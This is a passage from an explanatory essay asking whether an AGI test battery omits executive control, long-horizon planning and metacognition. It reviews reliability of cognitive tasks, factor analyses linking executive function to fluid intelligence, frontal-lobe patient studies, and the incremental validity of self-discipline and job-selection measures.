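| Give the direction of an arrow among arrows pointing the other way (flanker) | Extra time | 0.40, 0.57 |
| Cancel a response when a tone sounds | Estimated time needed to stop | 0.36, 0.49 |
| Respond to a target after a hint about its position | Time saved by a correct hint | 0.70 |
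| Judge numbers with the left or right hand | Extra time when hand and size of number don't match | 0.22 |
| Name a large letter made of small, different letters | Extra time | 0 |
| Questionnaire about impulsive behaviour, for comparison | Five scales | 0.70 to 0.91 |

The Stroop effect is very dependable. Hedge and colleagues cite a project in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments, and the effect appeared in every attempt. This is partly because the effect is similar from person to person. The Psychonomic Society's *Reproducible studies may not generate reliable individual differences* explains that when people are this similar, "you could almost swap your scores out for mine". Hedge and colleagues argue that this similarity can make a task work well in an experiment but rank people poorly.

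Subtracting one response time from another lowers reliability further. In the first group, students' response times on the flanker task had reliabilities of 0.74 when the arrows agreed and 0.66 when they conflicted, but the difference between the two had a reliability of 0.40. Some people respond faster than others, and the subtraction removes much of this variation. Experimenters do this to isolate how much the distraction slows each person, but it also removes most of the stable difference between people.

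Better tasks can make scores more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes a redesigned flanker task and a combined task that includes the Stroop, which both produced reliable scores in fewer than 100 trials. Even with reliable scores, though, a single factor for holding back habits might not appear. When Hedge and colleagues corrected their correlations for unreliability, the correlation between two tasks about stopping a response rose from 0.52 to 0.90, which suggests they measure nearly the same ability. The correlation between the Stroop and flanker delays rose only from 0.14 to 0.25, and some other pairs were negatively correlated. *A psychometrics of individual differences in experimental tasks* reanalyzed the data with a model that separates people's differences from trial-to-trial noise and found evidence that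 the Stroop and flanker effects don't correlate at all. Noise therefore hides some correlations, but "inhibition" may also be a single name for several unrelated skills.

A task that ranks people badly can still be useful for testing a machine. In the invented distraction task, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √1,300, or about 36 ms. A machine 200 ms slower than the average person would be more than five standard deviations away, too far to mistake for noise. A modest gap is easier to miss because, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out, low reliability also shrinks differences between groups. In this task, a gap of 20 ms, which is one standard deviation of people's true scores, would be just over half a standard deviation of the observed scores.

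Setting a pass mark on such a task also requires knowing how people do on it. The AGI Score requires a Stroop delay below 90 ms. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information* (Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues, 2024) reports an average delay of about 110 ms in 148 adults. The delay varies with the version of the task, and these participants responded by pressing keys, but an average adult might well fail the AGI Score's item.

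### The examiner supplies the goal

The psychologist Lee Cronbach, whose account of the two research traditions is the starting point for Hedge and colleagues, also distinguished between maximal and typical performance. Tests of maximal performance measure how well people do when they know what the examiner wants and try their best, while measures of typical performance record what they usually do. Intelligence tests and nearly all laboratory tests of executive control measure maximal performance.

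Examiners give test takers more help than it seems. In Salthouse and Davis's word fluency test, the examiner gives the participant a letter, one minute, and rules against proper names and variations on the same word. When Hedge and colleagues had students hold back a key press for one letter, the rule stayed at the bottom of the screen so that nobody needed to remember it. An experimenter remained in the room to check that everyone followed instructions, and the students received feedback on their speed and errors after each block of trials. For most of the tasks, Hedge and colleagues also discarded a student's results if accuracy fell below 60%, which would have removed students who lost track of the goal.

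All of this makes sense for researchers who want to isolate one process, but it also removes much of the work that executive control does in ordinary life. Löffler and colleagues quote a description of what executive tasks are supposed to share, the "ability to maintain task goals and goal-related information". In these experiments, participants can rely on the screen and the experimenter for much of this.

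Typical behaviour seems to be separate from performance on these tests. *Executive Functions and Impulsivity as Transdiagnostic Correlates of Psychopathology in Childhood* reports correlations of −0.01 to 0.03 between children's scores on five laboratory executive tasks and a questionnaire scale for planning. Questionnaires have errors of their own, and children may not be good judges of how they plan. But among the students in Hedge and colleagues' study, questionnaire scales for thinking ahead and perseverance had reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90, higher than most of the laboratory tasks. Adults, at least, seem to differ in stable ways in how they describe their own planning and persistence.

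If the two kinds of performance are nearly unrelated, adding more tests of the usual sort won't produce a factor for initiative. Changing the tasks alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a conventional test score depends on a success condition set by someone else, and open-ended goal pursuit means working without one. Psychologists could leave a person alone in a room with some materials and no instructions, but they would then have to decide what counts as doing well, and telling the participant would turn the exercise into an ordinary test.

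### Joint analyses of executive tests and intelligence tests

Psychologists test whether executive control deserves its own place in a taxonomy by giving the same people executive tests and intelligence tests and analysing all the scores together. If the executive tests measure something in common that the intelligence tests don't, they should form a separate factor.

Much of this work starts from *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (2000), in which Miyake, Friedman and colleagues tested 137 college students on three functions: shifting between tasks, updating the contents of memory, and inhibiting habitual responses. The three were distinct but related, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.63 between their factors. In *Integrating the switching, inhibition, and updating model of executive function* (2016), Jewsbury, Bowden and Strauss call this the best-supported factor model of executive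 function, though they also call the validity of the tests controversial. In 2006, Friedman, Miyake and Corley compared the three functions with fluid and crystallized intelligence, and according to *Binet's Error*, only updating predicted the two kinds of intelligence. Friedman and colleagues concluded that current intelligence tests don't equally assess the executive abilities that much intelligent behaviour probably requires. On this evidence, an IQ score reflects memory updating but largely misses inhibition and shifting.

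Timothy Salthouse's studies, however, suggest that executive tests largely measure abilities that are already established. In *Relations Between Cognitive Abilities and Measures of Executive Functioning* (2005), he analysed one sample of 328 adults and another of nearly 7,000, and found that most of the executive tests were strongly related to reasoning and perceptual speed. Salthouse and Davis then built a factor from executive tests and compared it with the factors for established abilities. It correlated with fluid reasoning at 0.87 to 0.98 in their three age groups. When they allowed each executive test to depend directly on the established abilities, the tests had nothing significant left in common. They concluded that "executive functioning" and "fluid intelligence" may be two labels for the same dimension of difference between people.

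In *How do executive functions fit with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model?*, Floyd, Bergeron and colleagues (2010) gave 100 children and adolescents a battery of executive tests and a standard battery of cognitive abilities. All 25 scores measured the general factor, and 24 also measured at least one of five broad abilities in CHC theory. A hundred participants is few for an analysis of 25 scores, but the result is more credible because it agrees with Salthouse's, which came from much larger samples and different tests.

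"Fluid reasoning" in these results may be close to another name for *g*. In Salthouse and Davis's data, the fluid factor loaded 0.99 on the general factor among both children and adults, and it rested on only two tests, matrix puzzles and copying designs with blocks. An executive factor that overlaps almost completely with it mostly reflects what all mental tests share. Individual tests that seem to demand the same planning, such as the Tower of London and the Tower of Hanoi, can evidently measure different things. Among children and adults, performance on the Tower of London, in which people rearrange coloured beads on pegs in as few moves as possible, was related to crystallized ability and not to fluid reasoning, while good performance on the Tower of Hanoi went with high fluid reasoning.

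Löffler and colleagues gave 148 adults three tasks for each of the three executive functions. They first scored inhibition the usual way, by subtracting response times in an easier condition from those in a harder one. The resulting inhibition factor had no significant variance, so there was no sign of a shared ability in which people differed. When they used raw response times from the harder conditions instead, all three factors appeared. But raw times also reflect a person's general speed, so they switched to a model that uses speed and accuracy to estimate how quickly a person gathers evidence for a decision. With these estimates, the three factors merged into one.

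Löffler and colleagues then added three simple tasks that required little executive control, such as saying on which side of the screen a plus sign had appeared. The general speed factor from these tasks completely explained the executive factor. The model's fit was slightly below the standard they had set, and they want to repeat the analysis with a larger sample. One of the simple tasks also required people to memorize a list of digits, so the speed factor may itself include some executive control.

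Two other analyses support the idea that most of what executive tests measure is general. Frischkorn (2019) found that the variance specific to the added executive demands was small and did not correlate consistently with anything else in the study. Frischkorn, von Bastian and Souza (2022), in *Individual differences in updating are not related to reasoning ability*, examined updating, the one executive function with a strong link to fluid intelligence. They suspected that the link was an artefact of scoring. Researchers usually measure inhibition and shifting by subtraction, which removes general ability, but score updating without this step. Once this difference was corrected, updating was no longer related to reasoning.

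Other studies find a much weaker connection between executive functions and intelligence than Salthouse and Davis did. *A cognitive neurogenetic approach to uncovering the structure of executive functions* reports a moderate correlation between 924 young adults' matrix reasoning scores and what their scores on executive function tasks had in common.

| Study | People | Correlation of the common executive factor with intelligence |
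|---|---|---|
| Salthouse and Davis | Over 3,400, aged 5 to 93 | 0.87 to 0.98 |
| Löffler and colleagues | 148, aged 18 to 60 | 0.43 |
| *A cognitive neurogenetic approach* | 924, aged 17 to 31 | 0.32 |

The figures don't measure quite the same thing. Salthouse and Davis used complex tests, and a correlation between two factors avoids much of the noise that weakens a correlation with a single test. The other studies used short computer tasks, and the 924 participants were all young adults, who probably differed less from one another than a cross-section of the population would. *Strong genetic overlap between executive functions and intelligence*, a study of 811 twins aged 7 to 15, also found that a general executive factor explained a substantial share of the variance in intelligence, mainly through shared genetic influences.

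The structure of executive control is unsettled. In *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues reviewed factor analyses of 46 samples totaling 9,756 people and found that the most frequently accepted model changed with age. According to Löffler and colleagues, when Karr's group reanalyzed nine adult samples, no model was clearly the best. Karr's group blamed small samples and a tendency to publish models that fit well but may not replicate.

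### Redundant tests or a missed ability

The natural reading of Salthouse's results is that executive tests measure the same ability as reasoning tests. This reading works well for most purposes in testing people, because an examiner who knows how well someone reasons can predict much of how they will do on executive tests, and learns little from giving both. If the tests do measure the same ability, a definition of AGI that includes reasoning and working memory already covers executive control.

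These results come from tests, however, and the tests may barely measure executive control in daily life. Subtraction is meant to isolate the executive part of a task. When Löffler's and Frischkorn's groups isolated that part, by subtraction or by other means, they found little stable difference between people. The overlap with reasoning and speed therefore comes mostly from the rest of the task, which makes demands common to any mental test. Hedge and colleagues suggest that such tasks may tap aspects of executive functioning that are relatively uniform across people. On that reading, nearly everyone who takes the test has the ability, so it doesn't show up in the statistics. The near-zero correlations with children's questionnaire scores for planning fit this second reading better than the first.

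A high correlation between two factors also doesn't show which is more basic. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* notes that, by some accounts, cognitive control is the main source of variation in overall ability. If those accounts are right, reasoning tests work partly because they measure control. That would help psychologists who test people, but it would be of little use for testing a machine, which might solve reasoning problems without such control.

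Even if two abilities correlated perfectly among people, an AI model could have one without the other. People with long arms tend to have long legs, and a factor analysis of body measurements would probably produce a single factor for size, but a robot with long arms may have no legs. Human abilities correlate because people share genes, development and schooling, none of which an AI model has in the same form.

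GPT-5's results already show some of this separation. It earned full marks for mathematics and most of the points for reasoning, but not the point for card sorting, which was very strongly correlated with fluid reasoning in the children Salthouse and Davis studied. Newer models may pass, but leaving executive control off a checklist because it is hard to separate from reasoning in people relies on a correlation that nobody has shown to hold in machines.

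## Brain injury studies: normal test scores with lost abilities

Healthy people who do well on reasoning tests also tend to do well on executive tests, so it is hard to tell whether the two kinds of test measure one ability or two. Brain injuries can sometimes help answer this. If a person loses an ability but their test scores stay the same, the tests did not measure that ability. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a dissociation.

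The argument has two weak points. First, patients who fail one test and pass another may have lost an ability that only the failed test requires, or the failed test may just be harder, so that mild general damage affects it first. To rule this out, researchers look for other patients with the reverse pattern. This combination, called a double dissociation, is uncommon in research on the frontal lobes. Second, scores from before the injury seldom exist, so researchers often estimate earlier intelligence from a reading test. A patient who now has an IQ of 115 may have fallen from 135.

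The patients are also a selected group. *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions* had to exclude 78 patients, 60 of whom had little or no test data because they could not cope with the tests. Most of the 60 had very large lesions, or areas of damage. Patients with normal scores and disordered lives come from those who can complete a set of tests, and doctors are more likely to write up the surprising cases. Many studies report averages from only a handful of patients. One or two people can shift such an average, and it can hide a badly impaired individual.

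### High IQs and disordered lives

The most famous case is Phineas Gage, a well-liked and responsible man until an explosion sent an iron rod through his skull. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, he afterwards moved, spoke and remembered normally but seemed no longer to care about his commitments to other people. Gage lived before intelligence tests existed, but in 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who could take one. Surgeons had removed a large tumour, leaving damage to the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes. EVR had been happily married, with two children and a leading place in his community. After the operation his IQ was still high, but his working life failed, his personality changed profoundly and he lost respect for social conventions. Because so much changed at once, his case does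 not establish which ability he had lost.

Frontal damage does not always have such effects. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with an injury to the right frontal lobe who did about as well as a healthy comparison participant on tests of intelligence and planning. In the nine years after his accident, he reported no problems in his family, work or social life.

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess tried to measure the kind of trouble that patients like EVR have. They tested three people with head injuries that affected the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. All three had verbal and performance (largely non-verbal) IQs above 112, according to a review by Chau, Law and colleagues, *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* (2025).

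For the multiple errands test, Shallice and Burgess took the patients to a London shopping street. The patients had to buy things such as a brown loaf and a packet of fruit pastilles, find out what they needed to know to send a postcard, and follow rules such as spending as little money as possible. In the six elements test, they had six small tasks to do in any order. In a later clinical version, which *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke* describes, the six are picture naming, arithmetic and dictation, each done twice. The person has limited time and must follow a rule about switching between tasks, and the score is the number of tasks they attempt without breaking that rule. Each task is easy, but it is hard to stop one to start another.

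All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests, which took 15 to 30 minutes, and they typically spent too long on individual tasks. Two of them did well on various other tests of frontal lobe function. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients had formed the right intentions but could not bring them to mind later without a reminder in their surroundings.

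An ordinary test gives such a patient little chance to fail. *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* explains that standard tests rarely require people to organize their own behaviour for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks. *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory* gives cooking a meal and shopping as everyday examples of what these tests leave out. Both require a person to decide what to do and when, and to alternate between tasks.

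Chau and colleagues review similar cases. One architect with anterior frontal damage had average or better scores on a wide range of tests, but he could no longer produce designs and had to retire. On a simulated interior design job, he used his professional knowledge to structure the problem but failed to come up with solutions. Another study tested 18 patients with damage to the frontal pole, the foremost part of the brain. They generally performed normally on the Tower Task, a standard planning puzzle, but planned poorly when arranging a trip for an imaginary couple within limits such as cost and time. The AGI Score's itinerary puzzle is also about a trip, but it is closer to the Tower Task, on which the patients did well.

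### Did the IQ tests hide a loss of reasoning?

In *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (1995), John Duncan, Burgess and Hazel Emslie argued that whether patients with frontal damage have normal IQs depends on the test. The Wechsler test that most clinics used gives a lot of weight to vocabulary and general knowledge, which patients often keep. Patients with superior Wechsler IQs scored 20 to 60 points lower on a conventional test of fluid intelligence. Fluid tests are the most closely related to *g*, so Duncan and colleagues suggested that *g* may largely reflect the work of the frontal lobes.

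If they are right, some of the famous patients had lost part of their reasoning ability, which a test of fluid reasoning would have detected but the test they took did not. The AGI Score does test such reasoning. The reply may apply to Shallice and Burgess's patients, since their high IQs came from a Wechsler test. It also weakens the evidence in *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test*, a follow-up to their study. An easier version of the errands separated neurological patients from healthy people even after an adjustment for IQ, but that IQ also came from a Wechsler test.

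However, fluid intelligence does not always fall after frontal damage. One study used the matrix puzzles from a later Wechsler test to compare 80 patients with prefrontal damage and 80 with damage elsewhere, and found no evidence that prefrontal damage was especially harmful to fluid reasoning. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues suggest a reason for such unclear results in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*. Fluid intelligence may depend on a specific circuit in the frontal and parietal lobes, so comparing all frontal patients with all others mixes people whose circuit is damaged with people whose circuit is intact.

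Duncan's group also studied a more specific failure they called goal neglect. In their 1996 letter-monitoring task, pairs of letters or digits flash on a screen, with one character on each side. The participant reads aloud the letters on one side and ignores the digits. Towards the end, a plus or minus sign appears, and one of these means the participant should switch sides. *Inattention and task switching performance* describes a version in which each pair and the gap after it take 0.4 seconds, so a sequence of 13 pairs lasts about five seconds.

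Some people ignore the sign during the task even though they can state the rule before and after it, according to *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities*. Duncan's group designed the task for patients with frontal damage and then found the same failure in healthy people, mainly those with lower fluid intelligence. They proposed that people turn instructions into a mental model of the task, and that this model has limited capacity and loses some of its contents when the instructions are complicated. This account links executive control closely to fluid reasoning, as Salthouse's statistical results do.

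Chau and colleagues describe a patient, Z.P., who had to respond whenever a particular cue appeared while he was busy with another task. He missed the cue more often than healthy people did, although he could repeat the instructions accurately and his general intelligence was average or better. His failure looks like goal neglect without low intelligence, though one patient is weak evidence.

### Patients and healthy people with the same fluid intelligence

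Researchers can find out how much of an executive deficit comes from weaker reasoning by comparing patients with healthy people who have the same fluid intelligence. Suppose a patient and a healthy person both have a fluid IQ of 90. If they make the same number of errors on a card-sorting test, low fluid intelligence is enough to explain the patient's errors. If the patient makes more errors, the injury has damaged something else as well.

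In *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (2010), Roca, Parr and colleagues compared 44 people with frontal lesions, mostly from tumour surgery or strokes, with 33 healthy people of similar age and similar estimated IQ before the injury. The patients' average fluid IQ was 91, against 104 for the healthy group. Everyone took a card sorting test and a word fluency test. A subgroup of 21 patients and a new group of 25 healthy people then took 12 more tests. The patients did significantly worse on eight of the 14 tests.

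| Test | Score | Patients | Healthy people | Deficit after adjusting for fluid intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting | Errors | 12.9 | 8.0 | No |
| Words beginning with a given letter | Words | 34.1 | 42.1 | No, but close |
| Iowa gambling task: learning which decks of cards pay off | Safe minus risky choices | −1.2 | 13.8 | No |
| Go–no-go: tap after one tap, do nothing after two | Out of 3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | Yes |
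| Explaining proverbs | Out of 3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Hayling: ending a sentence with an unrelated word | Out of 6 | 3.9 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Hotel task: dividing time among five jobs | Seconds away from an even split | 585 | 319 | Yes |
| Faux pas: noticing a hurtful remark in a story | Out of 20 | 17.5 | 19.1 | Yes |

The hotel task derives from the six elements test. Participants had 15 minutes to try five office jobs, such as sorting coins and proofreading, and were not supposed to finish any of them. They also had to press a button to open the garage doors after six minutes and close them after twelve. The ideal was to spend three minutes on each job. Someone who forgot one job and divided the time evenly among the other four would be 360 seconds away from the ideal, and someone who forgot two would be 720 seconds away. The average patient was between 360 and 720 seconds away, and the average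 healthy person was less than 360 seconds away.

The published averages and correlations give a rough estimate of how much of the patients' deficits fluid intelligence explains. The patients made about 5 more card-sorting errors than the healthy group, and a 13-point gap in fluid IQ would predict about 4 of them. A similar gap in the smaller group would predict only about 50 of the 266 extra seconds in the hotel task. The test measures fluid intelligence imperfectly, so adjusting for its scores removes too little of the deficit. That might explain a small remaining deficit, such as the one on go–no-go, but probably not the more than 200 seconds left in the hotel task.

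The five remaining deficits were weakly related to one another, which suggests that they partly share a cause. Patients with more damage to the front of the right frontal lobe did worse on these five tests than their fluid intelligence predicted, with a correlation of −0.59. Damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes had no such link.

The AGI Score includes card sorting but nothing like the hotel task. On card sorting, Roca and colleagues found no deficit beyond what weaker reasoning would explain. But their examiner made the task easier by announcing each rule change, so the AGI Score's version may measure something more than reasoning.

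Later studies mostly support the division. In *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* (2014), Roca, Manes and colleagues again describe frontal patients' deficits on card sorting and word fluency as entirely explained by fluid intelligence. In *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* (2020), Goitia, Bruno and colleagues found the same for deficits on the classical tests, but a deficit in theory of mind remained once fluid intelligence was accounted for. Their patients had no deficit in multitasking, so the study could not test whether that ability separates from reasoning. The evidence is least certain for word fluency. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, frontal patients were still clearly worse at it after an adjustment for fluid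 intelligence, and also slower on the Stroop task. Patients with left-sided damage did worst on both tests.

### Judging one's own answers

Metacognition is easier to isolate, because researchers can make a task equally hard for everyone and then ask how sure people are of their answers. In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) tested seven patients whose lesions included the anterior prefrontal cortex, 11 patients with temporal lobe lesions and 19 healthy people. In the perception task, two circles filled with dots appeared for 0.7 seconds, and participants said which had more. The computer made the task harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after a mistake, which kept everyone near 65% correct. In the memory task, participants studied 50 words, then saw pairs of words and picked the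 one they had studied from each pair. In both tasks, they rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after every answer.

Two people can both be right 65% of the time, but one gives high confidence ratings mostly to correct answers, while the other gives the same ratings to right and wrong answers. Fleming and colleagues scored how well people know when they are right by comparing each person's ratings with those of an ideal observer with the same accuracy. A score of 1 means that the ratings separate right from wrong answers as well as the person's accuracy allows, and 0 means that they don't separate them at all.

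| Group | Perception: correct | Perception: metacognitive score | Memory: metacognitive score | Average IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal lesions | 65.9% | 0.46 | 1.04 | 96 |
| Temporal lobe lesions | 65.6% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 102 |
| Healthy people | 64.6% | 0.88 | 1.09 | 112 |

The prefrontal patients saw the dots as well as anyone else and were about as confident on average, but their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Differences in IQ do not seem to explain this, since the result remained after adjusting for IQ. IQ was also unrelated to the metacognitive scores, although people with higher IQs did better on the memory task.

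The same patients judged their own memory normally, so metacognition may not be a single ability. If self-monitoring in machines is similarly divided, a good result on the AGI Score's hallucination questions would be weak evidence that a system notices errors in what it sees or does.

The study included only seven patients with anterior prefrontal damage, and their lesions extended beyond that region. Their difference from the temporal lobe patients was on the border of statistical significance. Fleming and colleagues also acknowledge that they found only half of a double dissociation, so judging one's perception may be more demanding than judging one's memory. They think this unlikely because both tasks required the same kind of choice and rating.

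### Losing control of the body

A man known as IW lost control of his movements, although his brain was not injured. At 19, after a viral infection, he lost the nerve fibres that carry touch and the sense of position and movement from below his neck. The nerves that drive his muscles were unharmed, but *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* reports that he could not at first move in any controlled way. Over several years, he taught himself to move again by watching his limbs and thinking about them. He has to plan every action, even sitting, and says that a head cold sends him to bed because he can't move when he can't think clearly.

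This report has no IQ score for IW, but he used deliberate thought to partly replace what he had lost, which is good evidence that he could still reason. *Somatosensory Loss Influences the Adoption of Self-Centered Versus Decentered Perspectives* reports that at 65 he used a wheelchair and was severely impaired when he could not see. Intact reasoning and working muscles were therefore not enough for skilled movement.

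IW's case is also relevant to the AGI Score's questions about embodied reasoning and mental rotation. In *The Effect of Chronic Deafferentation on Mental Imagery*, ter Horst, Cole and colleagues (2012) gave him a mental rotation task, which people can solve by imagining either a movement or how the object would look. His ability to imagine movements was impaired, but his visual imagery was better than that of healthy people. A person can therefore approach such a task visually without a normal sense of how the movement would feel. This is another reason not to treat success on picture questions as a sign of physical skill.

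Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that IW lost his sensors, which they deliberately exclude from a measure of the mind. That describes the case well. The case shows that a person can lose motor skill and still think, but not that motor skill belongs in a definition of intelligence.

Roca and colleagues' data contain a hint of the reverse pattern. Their patients had lower fluid intelligence than healthy people but were not significantly worse at repeating a sequence of hand positions (fist, edge, palm). But nearly everyone got full marks, so the test could not have detected a small loss.

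### How firmly injury separates the missing abilities

The evidence that an ability can be lost while test scores stay normal is strongest for organizing one's own time among several tasks. Shallice and Burgess's three patients were exceptional, but Roca and colleagues found the same weakness in a larger group and showed that fluid intelligence explained little of it. For executive control in general, the evidence depends on the test. Card sorting adds little to a measure of reasoning, but tests of holding back a response or an obvious word seem to measure something more. The evidence for metacognition comes from a careful experiment with very few patients. The evidence for motor skill comes from a case in which the lost ability was easy to identify, but nobody set out to measure intelligence.

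Long-horizon planning is largely untested. The errands and the hotel task lasted half an hour at most, and the evidence about longer periods comes from the life histories of people such as EVR and the architect, in which many things changed at once. The tests also provide almost no evidence about open-ended goal pursuit. Shallice and Burgess wrote the list of errands, though they let their patients choose the order.

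## Do the omitted abilities predict achievement beyond test scores?

Shallice and Burgess's patients scored highly on a Wechsler test but struggled to organize a shopping trip. This would probably not have surprised David Wechsler, who designed the original test. According to *David Wechsler, PhD*, a short biography from Pearson, which publishes his tests, he defined intelligence as a person's overall capacity "to act purposefully, to think rationally, and to deal effectively with his environment". He believed that "non-intellective" factors, such as personality, contribute to it. McGrew (2022), in *The Cognitive-Affective-Motivation Model of Learning (CAMML)*, quotes Wechsler's 1943 remark that scales covering these factors would come closer to measuring intelligent behaviour in actual life. Drive and persistence are examples of such factors, and they are close to the agency and goal pursuit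 that the AGI Score leaves out.

If Wechsler was right, adding a measure of such a factor to IQ should improve predictions of how well people do at school or work. The size of the improvement is called incremental validity.

### How much a second measure adds

R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for. With a single measure, it is the square of the correlation between the measure and the outcome. Incremental validity is the change in R²:

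incremental validity = R² with both measures − R² with the first measure alone

With two measures, R² depends on how each correlates with the outcome (r₁ and r₂) and how they correlate with each other (r₁₂):

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose IQ correlates with school grades at 0.5 and a measure of persistence correlates with them at 0.4. IQ alone explains 25% of the variance in grades. How much more persistence explains depends on how strongly it is correlated with IQ.

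| Correlation between IQ and persistence | R² with both | Gain over IQ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0 |

Persistence predicts grades equally well in all three rows. In the last row, though, its correlation with grades is exactly what its overlap with IQ would produce (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), so it adds nothing to what IQ already predicts.

A small gain in prediction is weak evidence of a missing ability, because a second measure can improve prediction without capturing a new ability. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.7, and the ability itself correlates with grades at 0.6. One test explains 25.2% of the variance in grades, and the two together explain 29.6%. The second test adds about 4 percentage points only because averaging two noisy tests reduces the error.

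### Self-discipline, grit and school grades

IQ leaves much of the variation in school performance unexplained. McGrew reports that about two thirds of students with a given IQ have achievement scores within 11 points of the expected value, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15, so IQ explains about 46% of the variance (1 − 11² ÷ 15²). Cattell made a similar estimate for grades and thought that personality and motivation could predict much of the rest.

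Duckworth and Seligman's *Self-discipline outdoes IQ in predicting academic performance of adolescents* (2005) is the best-known attempt to measure one of these other factors. They first studied 140 eighth-grade students, aged about 13 or 14. In the fall, they measured self-discipline using reports from the students, their parents and their teachers, as well as choices between sums of money. These measures predicted the students' grades, attendance, achievement-test scores and admission to a competitive high school program the following spring. In a second group of 164 students, they added an IQ test, a delayed-reward task and a questionnaire on study habits. Self-discipline accounted for more than twice as much of the variance in final grades as IQ did. Self-discipline and IQ together must explain at least as much variance as self-discipline alone, so adding self-discipline to IQ would more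 than double the variance explained.

The sample may partly explain the size of the gain. The students were college-bound, so their IQs probably varied less than those of students in general, and a narrower range of scores weakens a correlation. For example, if IQ correlates with grades at 0.5 among all students, with a standard deviation of 15 IQ points, the correlation will be about 0.36 in a group selected so that the standard deviation is 10. IQ then explains 13% of the variance in grades instead of 25%, although it matters just as much to each student's grades.

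A later study, *Does Self-control Outdo IQ in Predicting Academic Performance?* (2022), had the opposite result. It followed 589 students, aged about 12 at the start, for two years. Self-control and intelligence both predicted students' grades and their teachers' ratings of their academic competence, but intelligence was the significantly stronger predictor. Only intelligence predicted how a student's performance changed over the two years. Together, the two studies show that self-control is linked to grades, but it is doubtful that it matters more than IQ. Some of the link may arise because teachers reward students for handing in work on time.

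Grit, a popular related idea, combines perseverance with interests that stay the same over time. *Much ado about grit* (2017) pooled results from 88 samples totaling 66,807 people. Grit correlated only moderately with performance, and it correlated so strongly with conscientiousness, the personality trait of being organized and dependable, that it was largely a new name for the same trait. Perseverance predicted performance better than consistent interest did, and it explained some variance in academic performance beyond what conscientiousness explained. The gain over IQ could be larger or smaller than this gain over another personality measure.

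Most of these measures are questionnaires about how people usually behave. They don't test whether someone can plan a two-week project, so they are indirect evidence about long-horizon planning.

### Job performance

For two decades, the standard estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51, which came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. They treated ability as the central predictor and listed how much predictive power every other selection method added. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reduced the estimate to 0.31, which cuts the share of variance explained from 26% to about 10%.

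The reduction comes from revising a statistical correction. Employers only observe the performance of people they hired. If they hired the applicants with the best scores, scores vary less among employees than among applicants, which weakens the correlation, as it does among college-bound students. Researchers adjust the correlation upwards to compensate. Earlier reviewers based the size of this adjustment on studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job, where the range of scores can narrow a lot. They applied it to every study, although about 80% of studies tested people who already had the job. Employers had seldom used the test to choose those people, so the range had usually narrowed only slightly.

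Oh, Le and Roth argued in a critique that the narrowing can also be substantial among existing employees. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), a follow-up by the 2022 paper's team, replies that this would require an implausible combination of conditions. Employers would have had to hire a tenth of applicants or fewer, using a method that correlates with the test at more than 0.70.

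*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts the correlation with job performance even lower, at 0.22 in data from this century, or about 5% of the variance. One possible explanation Sackett's team reports is that manufacturing jobs have become less common and teamwork more common, and employers now judge performance more broadly.

The follow-up also combines six selection methods. Each method's weight in the table is how many standard deviations predicted performance rises when a person scores one standard deviation higher on that method and the same on the others.

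| Method | Correlation with performance, 1998 | Correlation, 2022 | Weight when all six are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Life-history questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Judging what to do in work situations | Not included | 0.26 | −0.13 |
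| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | −0.04 |

With the new estimates, all six methods together correlate with performance at 0.61, and the five without the ability test correlate at 0.56. These correlations correspond to 37% and 31% of the variance in performance, so the ability test adds only about 6 percentage points to the other five methods. With the older estimates, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.46, and the ability test added 22 points. Under the new estimates, an ability test alone explains about 10% of the variance, and adding the other five methods raises that to 37%.

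Tests of general ability therefore miss much of what makes people good at their jobs. Identifying what they miss is harder, because an interviewer's rating may reflect job knowledge, social skill and planning all at once. Conscientiousness, the measure on the list closest to persistence, has a weight near zero, perhaps because the integrity test and the interview already cover it.

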